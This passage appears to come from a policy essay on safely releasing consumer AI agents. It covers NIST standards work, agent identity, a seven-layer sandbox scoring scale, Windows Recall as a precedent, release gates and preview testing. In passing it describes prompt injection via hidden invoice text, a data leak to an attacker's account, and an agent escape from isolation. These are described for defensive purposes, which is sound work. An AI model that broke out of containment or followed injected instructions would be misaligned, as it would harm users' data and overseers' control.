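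NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. Its plans include security evaluations for "consumer comparison", which could help households choose between agents. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which are sets of security measures for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The downloadable outline covers predictive AI, not agents. "Super intelligence" is the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

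NIST has made more progress on identity, that is, establishing which agent acted and for whom. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, warned against giving a local agent all the rights of its user's account and pointed to strict sandboxes as one way to limit its reach, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Two months later, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles, including giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and separating what it may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings but acknowledges that current standards don't yet meet every principle.

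The October incident guidance has a different gap. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. It recommends outside auditors and pre-deployment tests in which operators attack their own controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and it treats a prompt injection as an instruction. The definition would therefore exclude an agent that follows hidden text in an invoice. It is sensible for studying agents that exceed their orders by themselves, but a consumer vendor that counted only control incidents would leave out one of the main threats to its users.

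### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

The agent sandbox taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, is an attempt to make sandboxes comparable. TechRadar lists its seven layers as compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength score:

| Score | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
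| 0 | Nothing | An agent that runs as the user with no sandbox |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | Proxy settings in MXC's preview, which a program could ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | The proxy that Docker Sandboxes runs on the host |
| 3 | The kernel, in a way that nobody can reverse once it applies | A Seatbelt profile on a Mac |
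| 4 | The absence of the protected resource | A Linux container with no network connection |

The examples apply the scale to mechanisms discussed earlier and are not the project's own scores. georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* also has a second score for how fine the control is, with 0 for no control, 1 for an on/off switch, 2 for a list of allowed or blocked items, and 3 for a separate policy for each resource. A product can therefore enforce a rule strongly but offer only a crude choice of rules.

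The scale usefully separates limits that a hostile program can ignore from limits that it can't. Its rule for data theft is weaker. TechRadar says the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. But Claude Cowork's early leak went through an approved address to the attacker's own account, so a product could meet the rule and still leak a tax return.

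The taxonomy also recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This works only if every action passes through the stronger product. If a container scores 3 for files but the agent's built-in file tool runs outside it, the container's score doesn't apply to that tool.

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST) project has scored 26 products, mostly from documentation, and supplies a program that tests a running sandbox. Its scoring instructions, written for an AI model to follow, could produce more scores quickly, but those scores would still need a hands-on test. In TechRadar, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder criticises the taxonomy for leaving out what happens after containment fails and how quickly a warning reaches a person. Both matter at release because a vendor needs to be able to respond when a container breaks.

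### Windows Recall as a precedent

Microsoft has already delayed one Windows feature, Recall, after outsiders examined it. Recall takes frequent pictures of the screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to release a preview with new PCs on 18 June. Researchers who obtained early builds, including Kevin Beaumont and Alexander Hagenah, found that Recall kept text from those pictures in a database other programs could read. Forshaw found ways to reach the database without administrator rights. Microsoft first made Recall optional, then postponed it and moved testing to Windows Insiders.

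Microsoft described a redesign in September 2024. Recall now encrypts the pictures and processes them in an enclave, an area of memory that Windows isolates even from its own kernel. Opening them requires the user to sign in with Windows Hello, usually by face or fingerprint. Microsoft also said an outside company had reviewed the design and tried to break it. General release began in April 2025, ten months later than first planned.

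Researchers have since found weaknesses in the parts around the enclave. In December 2024, a journalist at Tom's Hardware found that Recall saved a credit card number typed into Notepad despite its filter for sensitive information. In 2026, Hagenah published a tool that waits until the user unlocks Recall, then collects the decrypted data from the less protected program that displays it. Microsoft replied that the tool did not bypass a security boundary. This is similar to Anthropic's answer to Armadin, since Hagenah's tool also has to be running on the PC already.

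The redesign made the stored data much harder to steal. Recall is only a partial guide to agents, because it records activity on a PC, whereas an agent changes things. But its history suggests that early access for outside researchers can be worth a long delay. Recall was delayed because of public criticism, whereas a release gate would tie the decision to release to conditions set in advance.

### Gates before and after release

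A release gate is a condition that a product must meet to reach more people or stay available. A vendor could set five such gates for a consumer agent.

A *staged rollout* sends an update to a small share of PCs first. Suppose an update makes MXC apply too broad a policy on one PC in 2,000. A first stage of 1,000 PCs has a 39% chance of including at least one affected machine, and a stage of 10,000 has a 99% chance. But too broad a policy produces no error, so someone will notice only if each PC tests its own limits and reports the result. A staged rollout is less likely to reveal attacks than faults like this one, because an attacker who finds a flaw while 1,000 people have the product may gain more by waiting until 100 million do.

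*A remote off switch* lets the vendor stop agents quickly. Known Issue Rollback in Windows is a limited precedent. It remotely reverts faulty changes to the earlier code, but covers only changes unrelated to security. An off switch for agents has to stop the agent as well as any faulty container, because disabling only the container might let the agent continue with the user's full access. The switch also has to work when an attacker controls the agent's runtime, and do something safe when the PC is offline. A TechRadar article recommends automated switches because investigations of the OpenAI incident took weeks. An automated switch could stop harmless work if its trigger is too sensitive, so the vendor should measure false alarms before relying on it.

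*Repair deadlines* limit how long a known flaw that lets an agent break out may remain unfixed. The Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting an exploited flaw, but for repairs it requires only that vendors act without delay. Google Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A vendor could set a shorter limit for any flaw that lets an agent reach files outside its workspace, and promise to switch off the affected feature if it misses the deadline.

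*Published test reports* let outsiders judge the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic already report attack success rates for their models, and Anthropic has published figures on how often people refuse dangerous commands. A member of Microsoft's review team reported how Administrator Protection performed against 79 known bypasses. None of these results measures whether a compromised agent can escape an MXC container. A report on such escapes would need to give, for each container type and Windows build, the attacker's starting point, the testers' skills and time, the escapes they found, and which remain unfixed.

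Incident reports can leave out equally basic details. When TechRadar tried to score the environment that OpenAI's models had escaped, OpenAI's public account described its compute isolation only as "highly isolated" and did not cover its file or resource limits. An outside reader could not tell which controls had been missing and which had failed.

*Conditions for withdrawal* are the circumstances in which the vendor commits, before release, to withdrawing the product. Examples include a break-out with no fix by the deadline, a second break-out of the same kind after a repair, and the discovery that a large share of PCs run in permissive mode. Setting the conditions before release matters because a vendor has more to lose from withdrawing a feature once millions of people use it. The vendor would also find it harder to reinterpret the commitment if an outside auditor could confirm that a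 condition had been met.

### Should preview users be the testers?

A limited preview can reveal problems that laboratory testing misses. Real users have unusual folder arrangements, old programs and tasks that developers didn't anticipate, so a preview shows which permissions an agent needs in practice. It also lets researchers study and criticize the product before most people depend on it. Holmwood could describe the weaknesses in MXC's proxy because Microsoft had published the preview's code.

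The argument against previews is that users expose real data to a product whose safety is still in question. Most of them can't judge the risk, even with a clear warning. Other people may not have agreed to it, because the Windows agentic setting applied to every account on the PC, and a family's documents contain information about relatives, employers and friends. If an agent leaks a tax return during a preview, fixing the agent later does not undo the leak.

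A preview with no reported attacks or flaws is also weak evidence that the product is safe, because attackers have little reason to target a few thousand volunteers and skilled researchers like Forshaw may not test it. A vendor that wants a preview to count as a security test has to pay people to look for flaws, publish the flaws it fixes, and record how many hours skilled people spent looking.

A preview is easier to justify for testing usefulness than for testing containment. A vendor can learn which folders people need by giving the agent read-only copies of files and no network connection beyond the model service. The vendor can test for break-outs on its own machines with invented documents. It would use volunteers' real files only after the container had passed those tests. It could start with one folder and require a working backup before the agent changes anything.
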